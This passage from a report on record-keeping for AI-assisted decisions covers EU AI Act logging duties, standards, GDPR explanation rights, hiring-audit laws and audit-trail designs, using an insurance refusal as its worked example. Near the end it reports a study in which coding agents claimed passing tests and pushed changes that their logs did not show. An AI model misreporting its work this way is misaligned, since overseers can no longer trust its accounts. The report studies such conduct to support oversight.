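The article doesn't mention system prompts, retrieved documents, rejected drafts, retries or the text that a filter removes, but a provider could still have to log some of these. The Act's definition of risk includes risks to health and fundamental rights, and a filter that deletes medical guidelines from refusals could plausibly create such a risk. On that reading, the insurer's filter should log its deletions. But a provider could also reasonably call the filter a minor formatting tool and log only that it ran.

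The same uncertainty applies to the validator. A rise in retries might reveal a fault, so a count of rejections would help the provider monitor the system. An insurer that logged only this count could claim to have met the third purpose, but a reviewer of the patient's case would still lack the field they needed, the text of the approving draft.

The retention duties in Articles 19 and 26 do not close this gap either, because they cover only logs that the system generates automatically. If the developers never set the system up to save rejected drafts, the deployer has none to keep and breaks neither article.

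The law sets a fixed minimum for the logs of only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. These systems must log the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. They don't have to log the input data from searches that found no match. A person who was wrongly matched could ask an authority to examine the image behind the match, but an investigator who wanted to know why the system had missed somebody would have no guarantee that the image had been kept.

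### Two logging standards

Technical standards could fill in some of the missing detail. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging in AI systems, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it and links it to the AI Act. Once the EU formally recognises a European standard, authorities presume that a provider that follows it meets the corresponding legal requirements (a "presumption of conformity").

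ISO/IEC 24970 is the further along of the two. National standards bodies voted on a draft between 18 November 2025 and 10 February 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). Smith reports that it had reached the final draft stage by 5 June. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute, already calls it ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests that it has been published or soon will be, but the page still describes the European version as a final draft. The standard covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. It is meant for use with a risk management system, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*.

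The European draft is at an earlier stage. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), dated May 2026, went to national members for comment with a warning that it may change and is not yet a European Standard. It is mainly for providers, in any sector, and includes requirements for choosing which events to log, reassessing that choice, and storing and protecting the logs.

The draft's list of events follows Article 12 closely. It has headings for hazardous situations, possible substantial modifications, monitoring after release and monitoring by the deployer, but none for complaints about individual decisions. This approach makes sense because the standard has to cover very different systems, and a fixed list would suit some of them badly. It also means a provider's own risk analysis will largely determine what it logs. If the insurer's analysis did not identify retries as a hazard,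 its logs could follow the procedure and still omit the approving draft.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls technical standards a major challenge in putting the Act into practice and says they helped drive the extension of the deadlines. Because the standards are delayed, a provider designing its logging today has to work from Article 12's general wording and unfinished texts.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

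The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right that depends indirectly on records. When an organisation makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means, they are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice explained what this requires in CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found she was not creditworthy enough. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed technical account of every step would not be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible.

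The Court also ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, rather than simply refuse to disclose it. The authority or court then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

The words "actually applied" matter for record-keeping. An insurer could use its current settings to explain how its system is supposed to work, but to explain why the patient was refused, it would need to know which prompt was in force at the time, that the validator had rejected an approval, and that the refusal came from a second draft. The judgment does not require the insurer to log these facts, but without them it risks giving a clear explanation that is wrong.

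The Court suggested it might be enough to tell a person how much the result would have changed with different data. A company using a scoring formula can easily work this out by changing an income figure and recalculating. An insurer using a language model would need to run it repeatedly with and without a specialist's letter, as in the postcode test.

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so the employee's click may put the decision outside it. In an earlier case, SCHUFA (C-634/21, 2023), the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a loan. By analogy, a patient could argue that the model's draft was the real decision because employees nearly always confirm it. Records of how often employees change a draft, and how long they take before doing so, would be useful evidence for either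 side.

Article 86 of the AI Act creates a related right to an explanation, which also covers decisions where a person has the final say. For most Annex III uses, the deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

It is not entirely clear when this right starts to apply. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not change, and Article 86 is not in the postponed chapters. But the exemption for older systems covers the whole Act apart from its prohibitions. A system that enters service before 2 December 2027 therefore appears to be exempt from Article 86 unless its design later changes significantly. If so, the right will have little practical effect before that date.

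The Omnibus did not weaken the GDPR right. The amended Act states that it does not affect the GDPR, apart from specific provisions such as those on using sensitive data to detect bias. In November 2025 the Commission separately proposed amending the GDPR itself, including by letting organisations refuse access requests they consider abusive. This matters because people often use access requests to gather evidence for a dispute.

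### California's four-year rule

California's Civil Rights Council regulations, in force since 1 October 2025, require employers to keep personnel records for four years, up from two. The period runs from the date of the record or of the employment decision, whichever is later. If someone files a complaint, the employer must keep the relevant records until the case is over.

The rule expressly includes selection criteria and "automated-decision system data". The regulations define this data as data used in or resulting from the use of such a system, and data used to develop or customise it for a particular employer. This is much closer to the decision context than Article 12's "events". If an employer ranked applicants with a system like the insurer's, a rejected first ranking would plausibly be data "resulting from" its use, and a cut-off score would be a selection criterion.

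However, the rule covers records that the employer creates or receives. If a recruitment company's software calculates a score, discards it and sends the employer only a short list, the employer may have no score to keep. The same is true of a ranking that the software held briefly in memory and then rejected.

The regulations also give employers an incentive to test their systems for bias. In a discrimination case, evidence of such testing is relevant, including how recent and thorough the tests were and what the employer did about the results. An employer that lost its test results would have trouble using the tests as evidence in its favor.

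Separate rules from California's privacy regulator took effect in January 2026. From January 2027, they require businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including employment decisions, to explain the logic and the outcome to any affected person who asks. Many employers will then have to keep the data behind a decision and be able to explain it.

### When one organisation has the duty and another has the evidence

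Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that has to explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence. An AI-assisted decision may involve the company using the system, its software supplier, a cloud service and the developer of the underlying model. Companies often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the prompt, model version, retrieved documents, thresholds or later processing. Piernot gives no measurements, but the account is consistent with the default settings and sample traces described earlier.

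The SCHUFA judgment dealt with a simple version of this problem. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the customer could have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which generally did not know how the agency had calculated the score. By treating the score itself as a decision, the Court gave the customer a claim against the agency, which had that information. This solution works less well when five companies each influenced the result and none produced a score that determined it.

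The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its models, tools and services. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this requirement. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models are not.

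An insurer that built its system around a rented model would probably count as the provider as well as the deployer, because it put the system into service under its own name. It would then have to negotiate with the model company for whatever it needed, such as notice of version changes. Such contracts could help a great deal, but the Act requires them to cover only what the provider needs to meet its legal duties. If Article 12 does not require rejected drafts to be recorded, the insurer can't use the Act to make a supplier provide them.

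An organisation that adapts an ordinary AI system for a high-risk use becomes its provider, and the original provider must normally cooperate and supply technical documentation. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A customer that ignores the statement takes on all the provider's duties with no right to the original provider's help.

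Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep logs only to the extent that the logs are "under their control". If a supplier stores the logs and deletes them after 30 days, the deployer can argue that it never controlled them. The supplier of one component may not be the provider of the high-risk system, so Article 19 may not cover the supplier either. A careful contract can prevent this, but neither article directly requires the parties to give anyone control of the logs.

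### Keeping logs and erasing personal data

The longer an organisation keeps a log, the more likely the log is to conflict with data protection law. Under the GDPR, organisations may keep personal data only for as long as they need it, and people can often demand that it be erased. A log detailed enough to review the physiotherapy decision would contain a patient's medical details, so the insurer would need a good reason for each extra month it kept the log.

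The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, and the GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data that an organisation must keep under EU or national law. The most sensible reading is that the insurer can refuse to erase the required logs during the first six months. After that it needs another justification, such as the GDPR's exception for data needed to bring or defend legal claims.

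Erasing data can also hurt the person it concerns. If the insurer deleted the approving draft to protect the patient's privacy, the patient would lose the best evidence for an appeal. Under the GDPR, when an organisation no longer needs data but the person needs it for a legal claim, the person can ask the organisation to restrict its use instead of erasing it. The insurer would then store the draft without using it for other purposes. But the patient has to know that the draft exists, or at least ask for the whole file to be kept.

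A court can override a company's ordinary deletion of records. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally removed within 30 days, and data that OpenAI would have erased under privacy laws.

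OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. It did not affect business customers with ChatGPT Enterprise or a zero-retention agreement, so those who lost privacy were mostly ordinary users and smaller customers.

The newspaper had a strong argument for preserving the chats. If they were deleted, it could never show what they had contained, and OpenAI would have benefited from its own deletion schedule. OpenAI also had a strong argument, because saving every conversation is a very broad way to answer questions about copied news articles. In October 2025 the court ended the duty to preserve new logs, effective 26 September, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved.

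The parties then argued about how much of the archive the newspaper could see. In November Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026. As with the 300 patients in the UnitedHealth case, sampling reduced the burden, but it would not help a patient whose file was not in the sample.

The GDPR lets a company refuse to erase data that it has a legal duty to keep under EU or member state law, but an American court order does not automatically create such a duty. A company with users in both the US and Europe may therefore be ordered to keep data that a European user is entitled to have erased. The GDPR's exception for legal claims may sometimes resolve the conflict, but the company would have to justify applying it to the data concerned.

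The Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office a comparable power to order a company to retain all data and documents that the office considers necessary for checking compliance. According to Orrick, the office's exclusive authority covers AI systems built on a model from the same company or group, and systems integrated into very large online platforms or search engines. An insurer that rents its model from another company would not normally fall under that authority.

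### Reasons in the Digital Services Act's database

The AI Act's logging duties have not yet begun, so nobody can measure compliance with them. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, has already produced a huge compulsory record of decisions, many of them automated. It requires an online platform to tell users why it removed or restricted their content. All but the smallest platforms must also send each statement of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission.

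Each statement must include the facts behind the decision, the legal or contractual ground, and whether the platform used automated means. As written, this requirement calls for a better decision record than Article 12 does, because each statement covers one decision and has a field for the reason.

*The Digital Services Act's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) analysed all 353.12 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, about 3.5 million a day. It found that the platforms had only partly followed the database's intended structure, and that this structure did not fully suit their needs. It also compared the statements with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent. X had the most inconsistencies.

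*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) studied 156 million statements from two months. One of the most common reasons given was that the content fell outside the "scope of the platform service". This category is so broad that a user would learn little about which rule their post broke, and probably would not learn how to write an acceptable one.

The same study found that TikTok reported over 350 times as many decisions per user as X did. X also reported using no automation, while automated means accounted for most decisions overall. The gap in decisions per user may partly reflect real differences in moderation and partly what each company counts as a decision. Readers can't check either explanation because the database doesn't contain the posts.

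*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal et al., 2024) studied a sample of 131 million statements from November 2023 and concluded that the database's structure leaves platforms wide discretion. This helps explain how a platform can fill in every compulsory field and still give a vague reason. All three studies cover the database's first months, and the Commission revised the reporting categories in July 2025, so newer statements may be more specific.

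### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that the tools are in use.

The audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

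impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) worked with 155 student investigators to search for these documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and notices from 13 (3.3 per cent). These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. Wright and colleagues call a missing report "null compliance", since it may mean that the employer broke the law, uses no such tool, or considers its tool exempt.

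The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used tools covered by the law, which the public record does not show. If half did, and all 18 employers with reports were among them, the rate was about 9 per cent. If only 5 per cent did, it was about 92 per cent.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but the published results can't be treated as typical, because an employer with a poor result had a reason to decide that its tool was exempt and publish nothing.

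Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed people involved in these audits for *Auditing Work* and found that auditors also had serious practical difficulty getting data from employers and the vendors of the tools. Local Law 144 makes the employer responsible for compliance, but the vendor may hold much of the data.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a report on the city's enforcement. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of these may have innocent explanations, but the difference suggests that the department's review was not thorough.

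The department had also received only two complaints about such tools in about two years. One possible reason is that complaints were misrouted, since 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools did not reach the right department. Applicants may also never learn that a tool rejected them. The disclosure rule in SB 524 addresses the same problem for police reports.

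### From public records to private logs

These studies examined documents that companies had to publish, while the AI Act's logs will mostly stay private. Publication can make a company more careful about its records, but it can also encourage vague wording, which a private log partly avoids. The insurer could store the deleted sentence and the patient's request under restricted access, whereas the Digital Services Act's database has to leave out personal data.

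Private logs, however, are harder to check. Researchers discovered the platforms' inconsistencies by comparing two public sources, but only an authority, a court or an auditor with access could make such a comparison with the insurer's logs. The rates from these studies therefore may not hold for private logs, which could be more complete or much worse. But rules that let the regulated company choose both the category and the level of detail are weak for private logs too.

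The AI Act contains a choice similar to New York's, because a provider can conclude that its Annex III system is not high-risk, which would remove the logging duties. A market surveillance authority can reassess that conclusion, order the provider to comply and fine it for deliberately misclassifying the system, whereas a job applicant searching an employer's website can do none of these. The effect of these powers will depend on how often authorities use them, and the New York department's single finding among 32 companies is a reason not to assume that they will use them often.

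## Documentation practices that make a decision defensible

The AI Act lets providers decide most of what their systems log, so an insurer that may have to defend the physiotherapy refusal should design its own record. That record should make the decision defensible, meaning that the insurer can show a reviewer, with evidence made at the time, that it reached the decision properly.

### A completed record for the physiotherapy case

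The table fills in such a record, with invented dates, times and rule numbers.

| Field | What the record contains | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The patient's request for 20 sessions and a general practitioner's referral, received on 3 March 2026 | What did the patient ask for and submit? |
| Retrieved text | Clause 8 of the policy wording of 1 January 2026, which covers "medically necessary" physiotherapy on a general practitioner's referral; the search query | Which contract terms did the model receive, and were they current? |
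| Prompt version | The full text of version 14, including the 12-session line; the medical director's approval of 12 January | Which instruction applied, and who authorised it? |
| Model version | The provider's name for the exact release, and the settings | Which model wrote the drafts, and can anyone still run it? |
| First draft | An approval of 20 sessions, with a doubt about the missing specialist's letter | What alternative did the system drop? |
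| Validator's verdict | "Rejected, rule V4: no billing code"; a retry message asking for "a valid decision" | Why did the approval go no further? |
| Second draft | A refusal citing the 12-session limit and the missing letter, and a sentence on a guideline that supports 20 sessions | Did the outcome change, and what grounds did the draft give? |
| Filter's deletion and rule | The guideline sentence; rule F22, which deletes any sentence with eight or more digits in a row, to catch bank details | What could the employee and the patient not read, and why? |
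| What the employee saw | A copy of the screen with the filtered refusal and buttons to confirm, edit or refer to a doctor | Could the employee have weighed the relevant facts? |
| What the employee did | Opened the case at 14:07:31 and clicked "confirm" at 14:07:40, with no comment | Who confirmed the refusal, and how long did they take? |
| Letter | The final text and the posting contractor's receipt number | Did the insurer send the refusal in these words? |
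| Limits | "The click is not evidence that the employee read the refusal. The provider supplied no reasoning text." | What should a reviewer not conclude? |

A reviewer could find several faults in this decision. The 12-session limit is in the prompt but not in clause 8, so the reviewer would have to check whether it appears elsewhere in the policy. The retry message did not tell the model to keep its decision and add the code. The filter removed the guideline sentence because it treated the guideline's nine-digit reference number as bank details. The insurer could correct all of these faults without changing the model.

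The record does not show why the second draft was a refusal, which may have been partly due to chance, and it does not make the refusal right. On this evidence, the insurer would probably do better to pay for the sessions than to defend its letter.

Several of these fields come from published designs. Solozobov's format includes the time between the system's output and the human action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls for recording who adopted a recommendation and what override options they had. If the screen offered only a "confirm" button, clicking it is very weak evidence of agreement. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends distinguishing evidence withheld under a policy from evidence the system never captured, so a reviewer knows whether to request access or stop looking.

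### Versions of prompts and rules

A decision record that cites "version 14" is useful only if the insurer can still find version 14. The usual method is to keep prompts, filter rules and policy wordings in a version-control system, which stores every past version, and to have the software write the version numbers into each decision record. Nobody edits a released version, and even a one-word change gets a new number. Thousands of decisions can refer to the same stored copy, so this takes little storage.

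*Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026) proposes a system for documenting changes to the prompts used in government LLMs. Staff would propose and discuss each change, the system would store the reasons and the date, and logs would link every output to the exact prompt version that produced it. The system would also allow vetoes and appeals and record their outcomes.

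A version number can mislead if the software shortened or combined texts before sending them to the model, as in context compaction. Solozobov's format includes a hash of the active configuration, which the insurer can later compare with a hash of its archived settings. A hash of the complete text sent to the model would allow the same check on the prompt.

The argument for versioning is mostly logical, since nobody can establish which rule applied without the old text. There is also evidence that developers want old versions for their own work. Participants in *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025) searched for earlier prompts by their wording. They also wanted to retrieve prompts by how they had behaved and to recall the reasons for past changes. The study concerned developers, so it doesn't show how much versioning helps an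 outside reviewer.

### Reasons for a change, including its cost

A version-control system can show that somebody changed 15 sessions to 12, but the reason is often missing. Developers usually attach a short message to a change. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024), a study of prompts in software projects, sorted 204 such messages into specific and general ones. The general messages contained little information about the purpose of the change.

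A note with fixed fields works better. For the insurer's earlier move from setting A to setting B, the note would record both settings, the expected effect (360 fewer wrongful refusals and 150 more wrongful approvals a month), and the judgment that a wrongful approval is less than 2.4 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. It would also name the person who decided and include the strongest objection and a date for checking the forecast. The forecast is especially valuable because later data can contradict it. If wrongful approvals rose by 400 a month instead of 150, a reviewer could ask what the managers did when they found out.

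*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a proposal for controlling the most advanced AI systems, would require a similar record before anyone acts on a decision to release or expand a system. The record would cover who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and what happened afterwards. It would also include the name of anyone who overrode a warning.

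Lord Sales described English courts as reluctant to accept later justifications. That reluctance is a good reason to write the note first, though it does not show how often such notes change a reviewer's verdict.

### Waivers and overrides

A waiver is permission to depart from a rule, whereas in an override a person replaces the system's result. Suppose the insurer's validator breaks down on a Friday and a manager lets letters go out without it until Monday. A reviewer who finds no validator entries for that weekend might suspect that somebody deleted them. A waiver entry prevents this confusion if it gives the manager's name, the reason, the cases covered and an end date. The end date also stops a temporary exception from becoming permanent unnoticed.

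*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) includes a demonstration record of an override in the diagnosis of an equipment fault. The system initially scored a sensor fault at 0.907 and a faulty linkage at 0.839. A human reviewer rejected one argument for the sensor fault because a source excluded the serial number involved, and added evidence that replacing the sensor had not solved the problem. The sensor score fell to −1.016, and the reviewer authorised the linkage diagnosis. The record keeps both sets of scores and a written reason for each step, so a reader can work out how the reviewer changed the result.

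The insurer could ask for a similar sentence whenever an employee changes a draft. Asking for one at every click would probably produce stock phrases, as the reason menus did in the hospital study of drug allergy alerts. Asking at only a small random sample of confirmations might yield better answers, but the insurer would have to test that.

### The audit trail of Ojewale and colleagues

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) combines several of these practices in an audit trail, a tamper-evident, chronological record that links technical events to the human decisions that permitted them. The record runs from the choice of training data to the handling of incidents after release.

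Every event has the same core fields: an event identifier, a time, the system, the actor, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, free-form details, the hashes of the previous and current events, and an optional signature. An industry can add its own requirements, such as approval before the deployment of any high-risk system.

Software records technical events, such as the end of a training run, a change of prompt template or the triggering of a guardrail. People write the approvals, the risk waivers that permit departures from normal controls, and the attestations that something is true, for instance that a licence covers a dataset. Each of these three records includes its owner, reasons, scope and supporting documents.

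The team built a small open-source Python library to show that the design can work. It attaches to common training and web-server software and has a command-line tool for the three human events. It writes events to a hash-chained file, and a checking function reports the first mismatch. For each request to a deployed model, the library records the delay, hashes of the request and response, and, optionally, a short preview.

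In the physiotherapy case, this trail would show who approved prompt version 14 and when. The response hashes would let the insurer check that a surviving draft was genuine, but not recover a lost one. Nian and colleagues point out that the trail follows a model's lifecycle rather than an agent's run, so it has no standard events for retries or fallbacks. The insurer's developers could add an event for rejected drafts because the library accepts custom event types.

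Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another. A busy system may generate millions of entries, and one with several components needs matching log formats across them. The prototype does not protect confidentiality. The bank and hospital incidents in the paper are scenarios, and the team leaves to future research how auditors use such trails and whether the trails change behaviour. The prototype is good evidence that organisations can build this kind of log, but not that it improves reviews.

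### Outside records and checkpoints

An organisation cannot find everything missing from its log by checking the log alone, so the insurer also needs records from other parties, which it should compare with its own item by item. Suppose a contractor posted 1,203 refusal letters in March and the insurer has records of 1,200. The totals differ by three, but five letters could be missing from the log while two that were logged were never posted. The insurer should therefore check for both kinds of error.

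This practice has the best experimental support of those described here. Dai and colleagues found all 28 planted falsifications by comparing a harness's record with an outside ledger. Each record format needed a rule of 15 to 26 lines to split it into comparable units, and a short list of exceptions for text that the harness legitimately writes itself. Giving the ledger to the study's examiners did not improve their answers, so the insurer should automate the comparison. The ledger also has to cover the events that reviewers need to check. *HANSARD* places its observers at model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory and delegations. The posting contractor would see none of these, so its list could help detect a missing letter but not a missing draft.

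Hash chains protect the entries that remain in a log, but they can miss deletions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) reports 2,000 trials in which a program deleted a randomly chosen record from a sealed log. The hash chain alone revealed 88.2 per cent of the deletions. It missed deletions at the end of the log because no later record contained the last one's hash. Adding a regular attestation of the latest hash raised detection to 100 per cent.

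The 88.2 per cent depends on the length of the logs. A random deletion removes the last record 12.5 per cent of the time in a log of 8 records, but only 0.1 per cent in a log of 1,000. A dishonest insurer, however, could delete the latest records on purpose. To guard against this, the insurer could send the latest hash and the number of records to an outside auditor every night. Anyone could still remove records written since the last report.

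### The five-plane architecture as a design

Tallam's test is part of a larger proposal for controlling AI agents in companies. A "reasoning plane" decides whether an action may go ahead, and four other planes (network, identity, endpoint and data) carry out the decision with the company's existing security tools. The system can also pause an action, refer it to a person, modify it, defer it, reverse it or narrow the agent's permissions.

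Each decision produces one evidence record, which contains the decision, the policy clauses behind it, the full chain of people and agents who delegated the task, and whether each plane carried out the decision. The record also includes identifiers for related records, so an auditor with only part of a file can tell which records are missing. This would help in a dispute involving an insurer, a model provider and a posting contractor.

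Tallam tested only the core of the policy engine, with simulated agents and planes. The core calculated the permitted actions correctly for all 5,000 random delegation chains, and decisions took 5 to 15 microseconds on average. In 1,000 synthetic workflows, reconstruction from partial records never ruled out an action that had happened. This property is necessary, but even a method that ruled out nothing would have it. The results do not show how far partial records narrow down what happened. Tallam leaves a full test with live agents to later work, so the architecture is best treated as a source of design ideas.

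### Retention and holds

Organisations do not have to keep every field for the same length of time. As an illustration, the insurer might keep case identifiers, version numbers and hashes for ten years, drafts and letters for three, and copies of screens for two. FINOS asks every organisation to write down, at a minimum, its risk analysis and the logging tier it chose for each use. The insurer could add its retention periods and the reasons for them to the same document.

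A hold suspends deletion when a dispute begins. A complaint, an appeal, a lawyer's letter or a regulator's question should trigger it automatically, because an employee may forget to place one. The hold should cover the patient's file, the shared prompt and filter versions, and anything that suppliers keep. If the complaint concerns the 12-session rule itself, the hold should also cover other decisions made under that rule.

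A hold cannot recover what the insurer has already deleted, so the ordinary retention period has to be longer than people usually take to complain. The insurer can estimate that time from past appeals. If 95 per cent of appeals arrive within 20 months, deleting drafts after 12 months is hard to defend. When the software deletes a draft on schedule, it should log the date and the rule, so that nobody later mistakes a routine deletion for a missing record.

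The delay before the nH Predict lawsuit supports this practice, but one case cannot determine the best period, which data protection law also limits.

### Timed exercises in reconstruction

An insurer can test all these arrangements before anyone complains. Every few months, an auditor could choose a refusal that is at least a year old and give it to someone who had no part in it. That person would try to establish what happened, which rule was applied, whether the decision was proper and who was responsible, and would record how long the review took and every question they couldn't answer.

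The auditor should also deliberately remove information from some files, as in Zhao's proposed experiment, so that the exercise does not reward quick guesses. A result such as "four hours, with the filter rule missing" would give the insurer something specific to fix.

Tallam proposes a similar measure, the time needed to trace a disputed decision to the responsible policy clause and reproduce it, but reports no timings. The case for these exercises therefore rests on common sense. They take little effort to try, and a failed search does much less harm in an exercise than in a lawsuit.

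### The Singapore guidance and the Auditability Card

Guidance on AI agents from an international meeting in Singapore in May 2026 divides record-keeping among several parties. It defines auditability as the principle that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards. Under the guidance, agent developers should log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, and let users inspect what the agent did for them.

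Deployers should adapt logging to their own use, protect the logs against tampering, and set up alerts. If several agents work together, the operator of the software that coordinates them is responsible for keeping their audit trails consistent.

The guidance asks developers to record rejected plans, which many ordinary logs leave out, and how retrieved information influenced a decision. That influence is harder to record because a model's stated reasoning can leave out things that affected its answer. The guidance draws on the practices of AI companies and existing rules in several countries, and is stronger evidence of broad agreement on these practices than of their benefits, which would need testing.

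Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card for disclosing what a system records. Five of its six questions match their dimensions of auditability. The table gives their sample answers for Aegis, their program for checking tool calls, and possible answers for the insurer with its completed record.

| Question | Aegis | The insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Tool calls, with arguments, output, time and policy decision | Searches, model calls, rejections, deletions and confirmations, with their text |
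| Which phases does it cover? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls, but not chains of delegation | All six phases, including the validator's check |
| Which policies can a program check? | Configurable structural rules | The approved prompt version and the ban on deleting guidelines, but not "medically necessary" |
| What chain of responsibility is available? | The immediate executor and session; earlier links only in part | The employee and the owners of the prompt and filter, but not the provider's staff |
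| What protects the record? | Signatures and a hash chain | A hash chain with a nightly outside checkpoint |
| What happens if logs are missing? | No built-in recovery | The contractor's list of letters, and the provider's stored calls if it keeps them |

A hospital or employer could ask a supplier these questions before signing a contract. The last one is especially useful because it makes the supplier consider failure in advance. But suppliers fill in the card themselves, so a buyer should ask for a sample record and try to reconstruct a decision from it.

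### Cost and volume

For decisions like the insurer's, the objection that keeping records is too slow and expensive is weak. The delay measured for Aegis was a few milliseconds, and storage is cheap. If each record took 20 kilobytes of text and a 200-kilobyte copy of the screen, 10,000 decisions a month would need about 26 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary memory stick.

The objection is stronger for agents that take thousands of steps. FINOS warns that its higher tiers produce enormous amounts of data and that generating explanations uses many more tokens. Staff also have to write the reasons and search the files. Nian and colleagues answer that organisations can record selectively. This is the best reply available, but someone then has to predict which fields reviewers will need in a future dispute, and a wrong guess may leave them unable to answer a question.

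### Private data

A detailed record also contains medical information that somebody could steal or misuse. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording metadata instead of raw text where possible, and redacting the rest. The insurer could also store texts separately, restrict access and log who opens them.

These measures reduce the risk, but sometimes the sensitive text is the evidence. A hash of the deleted sentence would not show a reviewer that the sentence cited a guideline. Hashes of short entries also give little protection, because someone can hash every possible policy number and look for a match. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established which privacy measures preserve enough detail for an audit. The insurer can justify keeping the two drafts for a limited time, but this objection has no adequate general answer yet.

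### Surveillance of staff

The completed record shows that an employee spent nine seconds on a refusal. A manager could use this data to discipline slow workers or blame one person for a badly designed process. Ojewale and colleagues say that audit logs should not legitimise worker surveillance, and that access to the logs should be proportionate and auditable.

The insurer could replace employees' names with codes, release a name only in a formal review, and ban using these timings in performance targets. *Who Can Say No?* takes a similar approach to people who challenge a decision. A supervisor can read their names, but the public summary omits them so that junior staff can object without being penalized.

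The record can also protect the employee. The copy of the screen proves that the guideline was not on it, which shifts blame towards the people who wrote the filter. But employees have to trust the employer to keep its promises, unless someone outside the company holds the list of names. If they know that the software times them, some may also wait before clicking. Checking the quality of human review requires observing people at work, so the objection to monitoring can be reduced but not eliminated.

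### Evidence that helps an opponent

The record described in this section would help the patient's lawyer, so a manager might reasonably ask why the insurer should pay to create it. The usual reply is that a good record also ends weak claims early. Whether the record is worth the money therefore depends on how often the insurer's decisions are right.

Suppose an insurer faces 100 disputes a year. A full record saves it £5,000 in each dispute where the decision was proper and costs it an extra £15,000 in each dispute where it wasn't. If 80 of the decisions were proper, the insurer saves £100,000 overall, but if only 70 were, it loses £100,000. With these figures, full records save money overall only if more than three-quarters of the disputed decisions were proper.

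An organisation that makes many bad decisions therefore has a financial reason to keep poor records, and appealing to its self-interest will not fully solve this problem. The extra payments benefit the public because they go to people the insurer treated wrongly. This is a strong argument for legally requiring organisations to keep specific fields, since those that do so voluntarily will tend to be the ones with the least to hide.

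### Records that protect their authors

People who expect a review may write what they think will satisfy the reviewer. An employee could type "considered all relevant factors" under every refusal, and a manager could describe a cost-saving limit as a medical one. Software can produce similarly misleading text even when no one intends to deceive. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared coding agents' reports with their logs. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log contained only searches through the test files. Another reported sending its changes to a shared server, but its log contained no such action.

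The best way to make a decision defensible is to ask for statements that somebody can check. Anyone can write "I considered the guideline", but a saved copy of the screen shows whether the guideline was displayed. A forecast of 150 extra wrongful approvals is more useful than "we balanced the risks", because later figures can prove the forecast wrong. Reasons written before anyone knows the outcome are also harder to tailor to it.

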